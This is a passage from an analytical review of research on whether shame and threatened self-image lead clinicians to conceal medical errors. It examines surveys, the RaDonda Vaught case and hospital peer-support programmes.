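3. To call an event an error is to interpret it, and nearly every such event includes some detail that supports a kinder interpretation.
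4. Clinicians who feel threatened use that detail to reinterpret the event.
5. Once they have done so, there seems to be nothing to tell the patient.

Banja calls this tendency "medical narcissism", which makes it sound rarer and nastier than he intends. In *John Banja* (2005), a self-interview for Emory University's newspaper, he says that he isn't accusing doctors of a personality disorder and that everyone dreads looking incompetent.

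Clinicians may reinterpret an error as a complication, or decide that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was slight, or that someone else was to blame. In Relias Media's *Avoid putting self-image, pride ahead of patient*, Banja describes an anaesthetist who switched off a patient's ventilator during an operation and forgot to restart it. The patient was left with permanent brain damage, but the anaesthetist said he doubted that lack of oxygen had caused it. Banja also describes a surgeon who admits leaving a sponge in a patient but blames the nurse for miscounting.

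The most secure part of Banja's argument is that errors leave room for interpretation, and the least secure is that clinicians exploit this room because their self-image is under threat. When doctors asked Banja for his evidence, he pointed to the thousands of people who suspected that an error had harmed them or a relative, never got adequate answers, and went to a lawyer. Their experience shows that clinicians often fail to explain, but it doesn't show why. Banja himself mentions that insurers and hospital lawyers had long told clinicians not to admit errors or apologise for them, which is another reason not to explain.

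### Self-deception and concealment

Self-deception means believing something because one wants it to be true, despite evidence one would otherwise accept. If the anaesthetist believed that something other than lack of oxygen caused the brain damage, he deceived himself, and his failure to tell the family that he had caused it was nondisclosure. If he knew that lack of oxygen was the cause but told them otherwise, he was concealing the error, although the family would hear the same words in either case.

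Some cases are mixed. In *Problematic Medical Errors and Their Implications for Disclosure*, Banja (2008) describes a woman with terminal cancer who died of heart failure after a nurse forgot to reset a flow meter and she received a massive influx of fluid. Someone involved suggested the error might have been a "blessing in disguise", and Banja can imagine staff arguing that the truth would only hurt the family. Staff who kept quiet for this reason would be deceived about what they owed the family, but they would still be concealing an error they knew about, even if they thought it was kind to do so.

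Banja doesn't always separate the two. In PSNet's *In Conversation with…John Banja, PhD* (2006), he says that an "advanced" narcissist, an arrogant type he rarely meets, rationalises almost by reflex. He thinks that fear of lawsuits, censure, embarrassment or humiliation influences concealment among most other clinicians. On this account, fear leads to silence more often than full self-deception does. But he also says that ordinary anxious, overworked doctors may "search for a way" to excuse an error so that they can avoid disclosing it. Doctors who do this presumably half know that they need an excuse.

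In a memoir excerpted by KevinMD (2011), a doctor describes a similar state, saying that doctors who have harmed a patient will try anything to convince themselves they did nothing wrong. Because she can report this about herself, she had not fully convinced herself, at least by the time she wrote the memoir.

Protecting clinicians from punishment might persuade someone who is knowingly hiding an error to come forward, but it would do little for someone who sincerely thinks there was no error. In that case, another person needs to review what happened.

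### Can anyone test the account?

One objection to Banja's account is that it can explain almost anything. On this account, surgeons admit errors because their self-image is secure and deny them to protect a fragile one. But a surgeon who denies making an error may be right. Banja (2008) gives the example of a careful surgeon who cuts the bowel of a patient with heavy scarring from earlier operations. If expert colleagues would find no fault with the technique, calling the cut an error would misinform the patient. Doctors may also be honestly unsure whether an error caused the harm, or whose error it was.

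Bynum's recovery shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether a doctor is deceiving himself. He first believed that he had made a terrible error, and later came to believe that the injury may have been unavoidable. A self-deceiving doctor's beliefs would shift in the same direction, so the change alone does not show whether he was deceiving himself. Nothing suggests that he was, and he had good medical reasons for changing his mind.

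Researchers can partly answer this by threatening doctors' self-image in an experiment and observing how they respond. Alexander, Humensky and colleagues (2010), in *Physician Narcissism, Ego Threats, and Confidence in the Face of Uncertainty*, gave American internists a 14-item narcissism questionnaire as a rough measure of high but fragile self-esteem. About two weeks later, the doctors answered four questions from a board exam. The researchers told a random half that the questions were straightforward, so that any difficulty would shake their confidence, and told the other half that they were challenging. All the doctors then rated how much conflicts of interest, such as a fee for referring patients to a trial, might influence them.

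Among the 178 doctors in the analysis, those high in narcissism reported being less open to influence when their confidence had been shaken, as if to restore their image, while those low in narcissism reported being more open. This contrast was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level for openness to influence but not for two other measures, and it lost significance when Alexander and colleagues put back seven doctors whose answers they had judged implausible.

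The experiment shows that a defensive reaction of this sort can be tested, but it supports Banja only weakly. It did not involve errors or disclosure. The published coefficients also imply that the threat made doctors admit less vulnerability only if they scored above about 59 for narcissism, and the average score was about 49. A typical doctor in the study would have admitted slightly more vulnerability after the threat, although that difference could easily be chance. If only unusually narcissistic doctors react defensively, defensiveness cannot explain why so many ordinary doctors keep quiet about their errors.

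A better test would compare clinicians' judgments of their own cases with those of independent experts. Banja (2008) favours defining an error as something that skilled peers would have judged wrong at the time, which gives a standard other than the clinician's opinion. If clinicians regularly cleared themselves where their peers did not, some bias would be likely, though clinicians may know details of the case that are missing from the record. Researchers could then test whether clinicians sincerely believe they made no error by asking them to bet on the experts' verdict, since only those who do should bet on being cleared.

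### Two surgeons and one error

Another of Banja's cases can be used to test the idea of identity threat. One hospital's policy required an X-ray to check that nothing remained inside the patient, but surgeons usually began closing as soon as they heard that the sponge count was correct. One surgeon had already finished closing when the X-ray showed a small piece of gauze. The surgeon reopened the wound and removed the gauze, and the patient did well. The staff wondered whether to tell the patient.

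Suppose that two equally skilled surgeons each make this mistake. Both think that a good surgeon doesn't make errors, but Surgeon B also thinks that a good surgeon is honest with patients. The mistake threatens the self-image of both. Silence would protect A's self-image but would be a second failure for B, so the same wish to be a good surgeon gives B a reason to tell the patient. We therefore can't predict hiding from an identity threat alone, without knowing what the person's identity contains. Researchers would also have to find this out *before* the error, since otherwise they could fit an explanation to whatever the surgeon did afterwards.

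B's commitment to honesty protects better against lying than against self-deception. B cannot knowingly conceal the gauze incident and still feel honest. But if B can come to believe that a piece of gauze removed within minutes was never an error, B can say nothing and still feel competent and honest. In this respect, B has more to gain from self-deception than a surgeon who doesn't mind lying. The danger would be smaller if B's idea of honesty included letting someone else decide whether the event was an error.

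It also matters who B thinks is owed honesty. In the culture Bosk described, a surgeon could tell the whole department about the gauze, never tell the patient, and still sincerely believe she was honest.

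## Does shame predict concealment by clinicians?

A direct test of the common belief would measure how ashamed clinicians were of a particular error and whether they told the people entitled to know. Nobody appears to have published one, even in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have instead measured general distress, how easily a person feels shame, which barriers clinicians recognise on a list, and what doctors expect they would do in an imagined case. Even specialists in shame rely on general psychology for the link between shame and concealment, as Bynum and colleagues do in the article that presents DW's case.

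### Whom residents tell

In the best-known survey, conducted in May 1989, Wu, Folkman and colleagues (2003) asked 254 internal medicine residents in three training programmes to describe anonymously their most significant mistake of the past year. Residents had to choose a mistake that they felt responsible for, that had serious or potentially serious consequences, and that knowledgeable peers would have judged wrong at the time. The paper, *Do house officers learn from their mistakes?*, first appeared in 1991. Albert Wu, its first author, later coined the term "second victim".

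Of the 254 residents, 114 (45 percent) described a mistake. Another 56 returned a postcard declining to take part, and the rest did not respond. If this was the survey Wu recalled in his 2011 interview, the woman who apologised to him for being unable to fill in the form was not among the 114. Residents reported bad outcomes for the patient in 90 percent of cases, and 31 percent of the patients died. One resident noticed that a patient with AIDS had very low blood sugar but did not treat it, and the patient had a seizure and died soon afterwards.

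Two later surveys also examined whom residents told about their errors. Bari, Khan and Rathore (2016), in *Medical errors; causes, consequences, emotional response and resulting behavioral change*, collected replies from 130 paediatric residents at a children's hospital in Lahore, Pakistan, 128 of whom described an error. Fatima, Soria and Esteban-Cruciani (2021), in *Medical errors during training*, surveyed residents in all specialties at one American teaching hospital in 2018, and 109 of 286 replied. The table shows the percentage who told each kind of person.

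| Person told | Three programmes, 1989 | Lahore | One American hospital, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising or senior doctor on the case | 54 | 57 | 47 |
| Another doctor | 88 | 70 | 62 |
| Friend, relative or other outsider | 58 | 58 | 36 |
| Patient or family | 24 | 11 | 25 |
| No one | 5 | 21 | 8 |

The questions were worded differently (in the 2018 survey, "another doctor" means a more senior resident), so small differences between the columns mean little. The two sets of American figures for supervisors and patients are still similar, although they are 29 years apart. In both surveys, respondents rarely kept an error completely secret, but they usually did not tell the patient.

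This pattern doesn't fit a simple version of the belief that shame leads to concealment. If residents kept quiet because they couldn't bear to look incompetent, they would probably avoid telling other residents, who understand the mistake and are the people they compare themselves with. Yet they told their fellow doctors most often. Perhaps other residents feel safe because they have made similar mistakes, while a supervisor's disappointment makes residents doubt that they belong in medicine. But fear of a bad reference from a supervisor or a lawsuit from a patient would lead residents to confide in the same people, even without shame.

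### What the 1989 survey tested

Wu and colleagues found that residents felt remorse in 81 percent of cases, anger at themselves in 79 percent, guilt in 72 percent and inadequacy in 60 percent. Inadequacy is the closest of these to shame, but the analysis used only a single distress score.

They used two regressions to predict how residents said their practice had changed since the mistake, but did not use this score to predict whom a resident told. One regression covered nine constructive changes, such as seeking more advice, and the other covered two defensive ones. In the first, residents who had discussed the mistake more widely reported more constructive changes, as did those who accepted more responsibility for it. Neither result shows whether distress makes a resident more or less likely to tell anyone.

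One of the two defensive changes, however, was keeping mistakes to oneself, which 13 percent of residents said they now did. The other was avoiding similar patients, as DW did. Residents who thought the institution had been judgmental about the mistake reported more defensive changes. This is the survey's closest evidence on what predicts concealment, and it concerns how other people reacted. But the defensive score combines secrecy with avoiding patients, and few residents reported either.

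Some of the scales were also weak. Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely people's answers to a scale's questions agree. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The distress scale had an alpha of 0.79, but the scale for accepting responsibility had only 0.45 and the one for a judgmental institution 0.30. Wu and colleagues caution that skewed answers make some of these figures hard to interpret.

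The low figure for accepting responsibility makes sense given the scale's items. Residents scored higher if they had promised themselves to act differently next time (76 percent did), criticised or lectured themselves (62 percent), or apologised or done something to make up for the mistake (21 percent). Self-criticism may reflect shame as much as guilt, and apologising to a patient often involves telling them about the mistake. A high score could therefore mean that a resident felt ashamed, admitted the mistake, or simply resolved to be more careful.

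Distress and accepting responsibility had a correlation of 0.58. Unreliable scales weaken correlations, and a standard correction divides the observed figure by the square root of the product of the two alphas:

0.58 ÷ √(0.79 × 0.45) ≈ 0.97

Taken literally, this figure means that the two scales measured almost the same thing. The true figure is probably lower, because alpha tends to underestimate the reliability of a scale made of such mixed questions. Still, the residents who accepted responsibility were, to a large extent, the ones who felt worst.

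In *How house officers cope with their mistakes*, Wu, Folkman and McPhee (1993) reported that the residents who accepted responsibility were more distressed and also made more constructive changes. Those who coped by escape and avoidance, which includes wishing the problem away and keeping away from people, were more likely to make defensive changes. If the defensive scale was the one from the 1991 paper, the second finding links avoidance to later secrecy. That link is close to a tautology, though, because people who cope by avoiding things will probably avoid talking about mistakes. The residents might have been escaping from shame, or equally from fear or grief.

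The first finding is harder to reconcile with the common belief. If distress generally made residents conceal their mistakes, we would not expect those who took the blame and suffered for it to be the ones who improved. But a resident can learn from a mistake in private, without telling the patient.

### A reason built into the answer

In Lahore, 27 residents (21 percent) told no one, about four times the share in the 1989 survey. They chose the answer "To none due to fear / guilt/ embarrassment", which was the only option for residents who had told no one, even if their reason was that the error seemed trivial. The figure therefore cannot show that emotion kept anyone quiet. The answer also combines three emotions and leaves out shame.

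Many of these errors may really have seemed too small to mention. Residents classified 48 percent of them as minor and 19 percent as near misses, whereas the 1989 survey covered only mistakes with serious or potentially serious consequences. That could explain some of the difference between the two surveys in how often respondents kept silent.

All 128 residents who had made an error reported some negative emotion, so merely having one can't explain why some of them told people and others did not, although its strength or kind might. Bari and colleagues relate telling people to what residents thought had caused the error, but do not report whether residents who felt guilt (69 percent), inadequacy (40 percent) or fear (30 percent) were more or less likely to tell anyone.

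Residents who blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, or said they had missed warning signs, were more likely to tell no one. Those who blamed a complex case or an unusual presentation were more likely to tell the senior doctor. This seems to fit the appraisal theory, in which people keep quiet when they blame themselves. However, lack of knowledge was also linked to telling the senior doctor, and a procedural complication, which Bari and colleagues count as an external cause, was linked to telling no one.

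The two results for lack of knowledge could both be true. A resident who didn't know enough might either go to a senior for help or tell nobody, while residents with other kinds of error confided mostly in colleagues. The results could also be due to chance. With 13 causes and six answers about telling, there were 78 pairs to test, and about four would look statistically significant at the 5 percent level even if no real links existed. The link with telling no one (*p* = 0.001) is less likely to be due to chance than the link with telling a senior (*p* = 0.024). Bari and colleagues don't give the size of either link.

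### Reasons that clinicians give

Another approach is to ask clinicians what stops them. In the 2018 survey, 64 residents wrote about what might have prevented them from telling a supervisor. Fear came up in 25 percent of answers, judgment and loss of image in 20 percent, retribution and consequences in 15 percent, and shame and guilt in 8 percent, or about five people.

The small share for shame could understate or overstate how common shame was. Fatima and colleagues used a word-cloud generator, which picks out frequent words, and much of what residents feared was being thought incompetent, weak or negligent. One wrote, "I could not admit that I had failed or made a mistake", which expresses something like shame without using the word. But in their discussion, they list shame among the most common emotional responses, although their questionnaire did not offer it as an emotion.

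In *Breaking the Silence*, Elseesy, Almezraq and colleagues (2025) asked 255 nurses at a Saudi hospital to rate barriers to disclosure, including "fear of shame", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Fear of shame averaged 3.24, the lowest of the psychological barriers, and fear of losing the patient's trust averaged 3.64, the highest. The differences between barriers were small, with fear of litigation at 3.28. Only 18 percent of the nurses said they disclosed errors to patients or families, but the study did not test whether nurses who feared shame were less likely to disclose. Head nurses also sent out the questionnaire over WhatsApp, which may have made some nurses careful about what they admitted.

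Studies of self-image find larger effects, partly because of how they measure it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The barriers to medication error reporting by nurses*, surveyed nurses at a hospital in south-west China. The nurses' wish to save face correlated at 0.87 with the barriers they perceived to reporting, and so could account for three quarters of the variation in those barriers. Correlations that high are rare between separate psychological traits, so the two questionnaires probably overlap. A nurse who agrees that reporting an error would make her lose face, and that she worries about the consequences of reporting, has said much the same thing twice, and neither answer shows whether she reports her errors.

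A Turkish survey of surgical and internal medicine departments, *The mediating role of power distance and fear of negative evaluation*, tested whether staff who accept steep hierarchies are more afraid of being judged badly, and whether this fear makes them less favourable to reporting. The results were consistent with both ideas, but the effect through fear was modest. Because the researchers collected all the answers at one time, they could not establish which came first. People who already dislike reporting may come to fear what their superiors would think of it.

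People's intentions are also a poor guide. In *Exploring facilitators and barriers to medication error reporting among healthcare professionals*, Stewart, Thomas and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,604 doctors, nurses and pharmacists in Qatar, where staff were required to report every medication error and near miss. Although 88 percent agreed that they intended to report all medication errors, 67 percent had reported none in the past year. Some of them may have had nothing to report. In focus groups, staff described fear and worry about reporting, mainly because an investigation might affect their appraisal, career or relations with colleagues. Even a person with a secure view of herself could have these fears, because they are about what the institution and colleagues will do.

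*An empirically derived taxonomy of factors affecting physicians' willingness to disclose* (2006) lists 91 factors drawn from 316 articles and another 27 from focus groups. It sorts them into four domains that hold disclosure back (attitudinal barriers, uncertainties, helplessness, and fears and anxieties) and four that encourage it. Shame is not a domain of its own. The taxonomy does not rank the factors, so it does not show which ones keep many doctors from disclosing and which affect only a few. It was meant to help researchers design studies to measure each factor's effect, but they have mostly not yet done so for shame.

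### Getting closer to shame

The closest thing to a test is a study of 84 obstetric clinicians from three maternity units in Washington State. Researchers used a version of the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, which measures how readily a person responds to everyday situations with shame or guilt. They also asked how much the clinicians worried that reporting an error would harm their reputation, and whether they would keep an error to themselves.

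On average, the clinicians said they would not keep errors to themselves. Those more prone to guilt were even less inclined to do so, and those more prone to shame worried more about their reputation. These results fit the traditional contrast between guilt and shame, and they support part of the common belief, that shame threatens clinicians' self-image. They don't show that this threat leads to concealment, because a clinician can worry about her reputation and still report the error.

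Another limit is that a person's proneness to shame may not match how much shame they felt over a particular error. The answers about secrecy were attitudes, which clinicians may not act on. With only 84 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.21 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a weak link between shame and secrecy.

In a survey, researchers rarely know whether an error happened or whether the clinician noticed it, but in a simulation they can watch. Batmaz, Biyik Bayram and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' simulation-based medical error experiences*, put nurses at a university hospital through scenarios involving errors. Some nurses concealed the error and others disclosed it. Influences on what they did included protecting their professional image, avoiding blame, treating errors as normal, ethical values and gaps in knowledge. The nurses reported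 guilt, anger, worry and sadness, but also calmness.

This is some of the best evidence for Banja's argument that self-image can lead to concealment, but the study was qualitative and not designed to estimate how often each motive led to silence. The calmness is also relevant, because a nurse who thinks errors are normal could hide one without much distress. If concealment sometimes comes from indifference, a survey that measures only shame will miss some of the people who hide errors. However, a simulated patient cannot suffer, so the nurses may have been calmer and more willing to conceal errors than they would be on a ward.

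Shame might also delay disclosure without preventing it. *Promoting a culture of sharing the error* reports interviews with residents about how they came to disclose their errors. The residents first felt panic and depression, then shame and guilt, and in this phase they were not able to tell anyone, though they did later. A survey months afterwards would count them as open, but a patient given the wrong drug may need someone to speak up within minutes. The residents were also coping with an emergency at first, which would have kept many people from talking whatever they felt. Because the account follows residents who eventually disclosed, it offers little evidence about any who never did.

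### Feeling responsible

In a survey of 297 primary care physicians in Washington, Massachusetts and Georgia, those who felt more responsible for an error were more willing to disclose it, the opposite of what we would expect if self-blame led to concealment. The physicians read two hypothetical cases in which several doctors shared responsibility, one about a late diagnosis of a woman's breast cancer and the other about a slow response to a patient's symptoms caused by poor coordination. The researchers asked whether the physicians would apologise, explain what had happened and why, and describe plans to prevent a recurrence.

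Most would not have done all of this in either case. Clinicians intended to disclose more if they felt more personally responsible, thought the event more serious or placed more value on patient-centred communication. These were the strongest predictors. The researchers also looked at expectations of a lawsuit, time pressure and support from the organisation.

This agrees with the finding that guilt-prone clinicians are less inclined to conceal errors, and with the 2006 taxonomy, in which all four domains of factors that encourage disclosure are responsibilities to the patient, oneself, the profession and the community. But it doesn't rule out that shame leads to concealment, because physicians can feel responsible without condemning their whole self, and are unlikely to condemn themselves that way when reading about a hypothetical delay in diagnosis. Some physicians may also have held back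 because they thought another doctor in the scenario should disclose the error.

Clinicians who accept responsibility for an error may still not disclose it. In *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, a survey in northern Malaysia, 89 percent of doctors said they would take full responsibility for an imagined insulin overdose, but only 51 percent said they would tell the patient. Half of the doctors believed that they disclosed errors to their patients, but only 28 of 276 (10 percent) gave answers that met the researchers' definition of disclosure. Other studies that ask clinicians whether they told the patient could be off by a similar margin.

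### How severity can reverse the result

Even if a study measured shame and disclosure in the same clinicians, a simple comparison could give the wrong answer, because the severity of an error may affect both. In the following invented example, 100 clinicians are ashamed of an error and 100 are not. Most of the ashamed clinicians made severe errors, and most of the others made mild ones.

| | Ashamed clinicians who told | Other clinicians who told |
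|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 48 of 80 (60%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Mild errors | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| All errors | 50 of 100 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

Shame lowers the chance of disclosure by 15 percentage points for both severe and mild errors. Overall, however, ashamed clinicians disclose more often, by 15 points, because they made far more of the severe errors, which all clinicians are more likely to disclose. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that shame makes clinicians more likely to disclose their errors.

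Comparing errors of equal severity corrects the misleading impression. The example contains 100 severe and 100 mild errors. If every clinician were ashamed, they would disclose 60 percent of the severe errors and 10 percent of the mild ones, or 35 percent overall. If none were ashamed, they would disclose 75 percent of the severe errors and 25 percent of the mild ones, or 50 percent overall.

The reversal depends on how strongly shame is associated with the severity of the error. If 65 of the ashamed clinicians had made severe errors instead of 80, and 35 of the others instead of 20, 42.5 percent of each group would disclose their errors and shame would appear to have no effect. In real data the association may well be weaker than this. *Residents' responses to medical error* found stronger reactions when patients had bad outcomes, but in the survey by Aikawa and colleagues the most serious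 harm was associated with only slightly more distress.

It is also unclear whether clinicians are more open about severe errors. The physicians who read about the late cancer diagnosis intended to disclose more when they thought the event was serious. But according to a review, *Ethics education for pediatric residents*, doctors are more likely to report an error when it is less serious. Doctors interviewed for *Thoughts and Behaviors of Chinese and Japanese Doctors* disagreed. Some Chinese doctors said that a serious and obvious error has to be disclosed because nobody could hide it, and that a minor one can go unmentioned. Others said that a serious error cannot be admitted because any explanation would make matters worse.

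If clinicians are less open about severe errors, and shame is more common after them, a comparison that ignores severity will overstate the effect of shame. Suppose that 10 percent of ashamed clinicians and 25 percent of the others disclose severe errors, and that 60 and 75 percent disclose mild ones. Shame then lowers disclosure by 15 percentage points for both kinds of error. But if 80 percent of the ashamed clinicians and 20 percent of the others had made severe errors, 20 percent of ashamed clinicians would disclose overall, against 65 percent of the others. The apparent effect would be 45 points, three times the real one.

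Adjusting for severity would help only if someone other than the clinician judged it. An ashamed clinician may rate the same error as more severe, so her rating would partly reflect her shame. Researchers would also need to record how visible the error was. According to the paediatric review, residents are much more likely to disclose an error that is obvious to the child's parents, and an obvious error is probably also more shameful.

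### Other explanations for silence

An ashamed clinician may stay silent for reasons other than shame. She may fear a lawsuit, be unsure whether the error caused the harm, or have learned from senior doctors not to discuss errors. One resident quoted in *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care* had been taught about complaints at university, but little about what to do after an error.

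A clinician may also believe that telling the patient is somebody else's job. In *The aftermath of adverse events in Spanish primary care*, 64 percent of hospital doctors said they had personally helped inform a patient or family about an adverse event, compared with 29 percent of hospital nurses. In primary care, the figures were 47 and 25 percent. (The paper's summary says that nurses were more likely to have done it, which contradicts these figures.) The gap probably exists because teams expect the doctor to have the conversation, since nurses seem unlikely to be so much more ashamed than doctors.

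The Spanish survey covered both guilt and informing patients in more than a thousand clinicians, but researchers can't use it to connect the two. Its questions about emotion, like those about the second-victim experience, covered colleagues as well as the respondents themselves, so a nurse who had informed a patient might have been describing the guilt of the doctor she worked with.

Finally, silence may cause some of the distress. *Attempting to protect self and patient*, a study of intensive care nurses, linked not disclosing an error to fear, anxiety and preoccupation, and disclosing it to satisfaction and self-confidence. But the nurses may have kept quiet about the errors that troubled them most from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure shame soon after the error, before the clinician had decided whether to disclose it.

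### RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch the sedative midazolam for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught knew the drug by its brand name, Versed. When she couldn't find it in the electronic drug cabinet, she used an override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. Murphey was left unmonitored, stopped breathing and died the next day.

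Vaught reported the error after another nurse asked her about it, although commentators often say that she reported it at once. After Murphey's collapse, the other nurse looked at the leftover medicine, saw that it was vecuronium and asked Vaught whether she had given it. Vaught then told the doctors treating Murphey. She continued to admit the error to investigators and later told the state nursing board that Murphey was dead because of her and that she thought about it every day. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to probation.

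Vaught was deeply distressed by her fatal error and still told the truth about it, so distress does not always lead to concealment. Her case shows less about shame, because her public statements are about what she did to Murphey, which sounds more like guilt. Another nurse also had the vial by the time Vaught spoke to the doctors, and nobody can know what Vaught would have done if that nurse had thrown it away.

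Others at the hospital were less open. The doctors who reported Murphey's death to the medical examiner did not mention the vecuronium, and the examiner's office initially classified the death as natural. The hospital did not report the error to state or federal regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip the following autumn.

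## Does relieving distress make clinicians more open?

If shame makes clinicians hide errors, reducing that shame should make them more likely to disclose errors. A hospital can test this by helping some clinicians before others, which gives clearer evidence than a survey comparing clinicians who happen to be ashamed with those who aren't. The hospital can either comfort clinicians after an error or make the workplace less judgmental, so that they have less to fear from admitting one.

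Both kinds of help could lead clinicians to tell more patients about errors even if shame played no part. A peer who listens may also explain how to talk to the family, and a kinder manager makes a bad appraisal less likely. Researchers would therefore have to measure shame as well as disclosure. If shame fell and clinicians still told no more patients, that would be evidence against the common belief that relieving distress makes clinicians more open, unless something else was stopping them. According to HealthLeaders, hospital lawyers very often told second victims not to discuss what had happened except with investigators, and comforting clinicians does not remove that obstacle.

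### How peer support works

The University of Missouri's health system, where Scott and colleagues did their interviews, started a peer-support programme called the forYOU Team in 2009. Hirschinger, Scott and Hahn-Cover describe its three tiers in *Clinician Support*. After a distressing event, supervisors and colleagues on the unit watch for anyone struggling and offer comfort. If that isn't enough, a trained volunteer talks to the person one-on-one, for 24 minutes on average, or senior team members lead an hour-long session for everyone involved. People who need more get quick access to a counsellor, psychologist or chaplain. AHRQ PSNet estimates that the three tiers meet the needs of about 60, 30 and 10 percent of affected staff, respectively.

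The volunteers usually initiate contact, because distressed clinicians often suffer in silence or wait for someone to approach them. A nurse who has told nobody about her error could therefore get help if a colleague notices that she is behaving differently. Doctors worried most about lawsuits, while other staff worried most about losing their licence and then their job.

Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore runs a telephone support programme for staff called RISE (Resilience in Stressful Events). It grew out of the death of a toddler, Josie King, at the hospital in 2001, which still pained some of the nurses almost ten years later. Staff can call at any hour after a traumatic event with a patient, and the hospital also encourages supervisors and colleagues to call. A trained volunteer then meets the person or the whole team. The Johns Hopkins Armstrong Institute's *Using the RISE Toolkit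 Preview* (2013) recommends 20 hours of training for volunteers, a debriefing after each call and monthly meetings to learn from cases.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Continued Support for the Second Victims* lists seven principles for conversations with distressed colleagues: show up, stay calm, listen, empathise, avoid fixing, maintain confidentiality and activate a debrief. A volunteer may draw a colleague's attention away from the event by telling them they are safe and asking them to check their own pulse. None of the principles concerns telling the patient what happened.

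Few of the conversations are about errors. Busch, Moretti and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting the Psychological Well-Being of Healthcare Providers*, report that medical errors accounted for 5 percent of RISE's 119 encounters in its first 52 months, or about six. In Missouri, errors led to 17 percent of the one-to-one conversations and only 2 of the 83 group sessions. Most of the rest followed unexpected patient outcomes or personal and professional crises. Clinicians who have made an error may be avoiding the programmes, or errors may be less common than the other events. Either way, a programme could comfort many people without reaching many who have an error to hide.

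### What hospitals have measured

Busch and colleagues reviewed 16 articles on 12 programmes and other forms of support, nearly all of them American. The articles mostly reported how many people used the support and whether they liked it. Busch and colleagues report no counts of errors that clinicians disclosed or reported, and they leave the effect on disclosure to future research. Hirschinger and colleagues write that a safe environment increases reporting, but give no figures.

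Dukhanin, Edrees and colleagues (2018), in *Case*, evaluated RISE in the paediatrics department where it began. They surveyed the whole department before the programme started and again four years later, rather than questioning callers, who might be vulnerable and had been promised confidentiality. The share of staff who had turned to an organisational service about an incident rose from 4 to 10 percent, and the share who thought such support was available to them rose from 41 to 60 percent. But the share who would want to talk to someone about an unexpected event fell from 85 to 71 percent, which one would not expect if RISE had made staff more open. Fewer than a quarter of staff replied each time, so the two groups of respondents may have differed.

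Some comments in these surveys show how support might even discourage disclosure. One person said that talking helped them learn that their performance "could not have changed the outcome for this patient". Others valued hearing that everyone had done their best. The reassurance may have been true and kind, but a volunteer who hears one side of a story cannot know whether there was an error. A clinician who is already looking for an excuse, as Banja describes, could find one in such reassurance.

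Evidence on sick leave and turnover comes from what nurses predicted they would do. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of a Support Program for Nursing Staff*, Moran, Wu and colleagues (2017) modelled costs over one year with and without RISE. The Johns Hopkins Armstrong Institute's *Supporting second victims also helps hospital budgets* (2017) explains that nurses estimated how likely they were to take time off or resign after a stressful event. They were almost four times as likely to predict leaving if they got no peer support after a serious event such as an unexpected death. The model's estimated saving was nearly $22,600 for each nurse helped. Nobody had checked who actually resigned, and clinicians' predictions about their own reactions can be very inaccurate, as the Japanese and American surveys suggested.

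The closest evidence on openness is a comparison of staff who did and did not receive support. In *Second Victim Support*, Scott analysed 4,228 responses to safety surveys at three Missouri hospitals between 2007 and 2013. The surveys covered 12 aspects of safety culture, including error reporting and the institution's response to errors, and asked for an overall safety grade. About a quarter of respondents said that a safety event in the past year had caused them personal problems. Of these, staff who had received support from someone at work gave ratings similar to those of staff without such problems, while those who had received no support gave clearly lower ratings on 12 of the 13 measures.

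Scott concludes that support improves the safety culture, but good units probably both support their staff and earn higher ratings. The gap in ratings between supported and unsupported staff widened as the programme grew. That could mean the programme was working, or that the people still without support were increasingly those in the worst units. The respondents were nurses and allied health staff, not doctors, and they gave opinions about safety rather than reporting whether anyone admitted an error.

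More recent work has not filled the gap. *Getting by "With a Little Help From My Friends"*, a 2026 review, says that research has consistently shown peer support to be effective, but describes that research as mostly observational studies and evaluations of how hospitals implemented programmes. Support also fails to reach many clinicians. Fisher, Djerassi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,842 doctors and nurses at 14 Israeli hospitals for *Uncovering unmet needs in healthcare teams*. Embarrassment after an error was common, averaging 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 6. Just over half wanted a colleague to talk to, but only 37 percent knew that formal support existed. Of those who answered a question about using it, a fifth had used it, and more than half said that nobody had offered them any.

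A hospital could run the missing test by introducing peer support one ward at a time, in random order. Reviewers would search charts on every ward for errors and check whether the patients had been told about them, while anonymous questionnaires could track shame. The study would protect confidentiality because it would compare whole wards before and after support began, without identifying who had called for help.

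### Residents' surroundings and their worst errors

A few studies have examined how clinicians' workplace culture relates to their disclosure of errors. Kronman, Paasche-Orlow and Orlander (2011), in *Factors associated with disclosure of medical errors by housestaff*, asked medicine and surgery residents at Boston Medical Center to describe their worst error anonymously. The residents also rated how well their team, training programme and clinical unit supported learning from errors. Of the 97 residents in the analysis, 31 percent had apologised for the situation, but only 17 percent had told the patient or family about the error, so some must have apologised without disclosing it. Residents who rated this support more highly were more likely to have disclosed the error (*p* = 0.04) and to have apologised (*p* = 0.05).

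This study measured what residents said they had done, which makes it more useful than a survey of intentions, and it had a high response rate of 91 percent. But only about 16 residents had disclosed their error, and the statistical evidence was borderline. Residents rated their teams after the event, so a resident whose team had helped her through a difficult conversation with the family might have rated the team more highly as a result. Kronman and colleagues did not report whether residents in better surroundings felt less shame. Those residents may instead have feared punishment less, or learned how to disclose errors by watching senior doctors do it.

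### When better units record more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, came across a similar pattern by accident. In the early 1990s she joined a team of Harvard researchers counting medication errors in hospitals. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) describes how she used this opportunity to test whether nursing units with better leadership and relationships made fewer errors. Instead, across eight units, those whose members rated the nurse manager and the unit more highly had higher rates of detected errors, and differences in how ill the patients were did not explain this.

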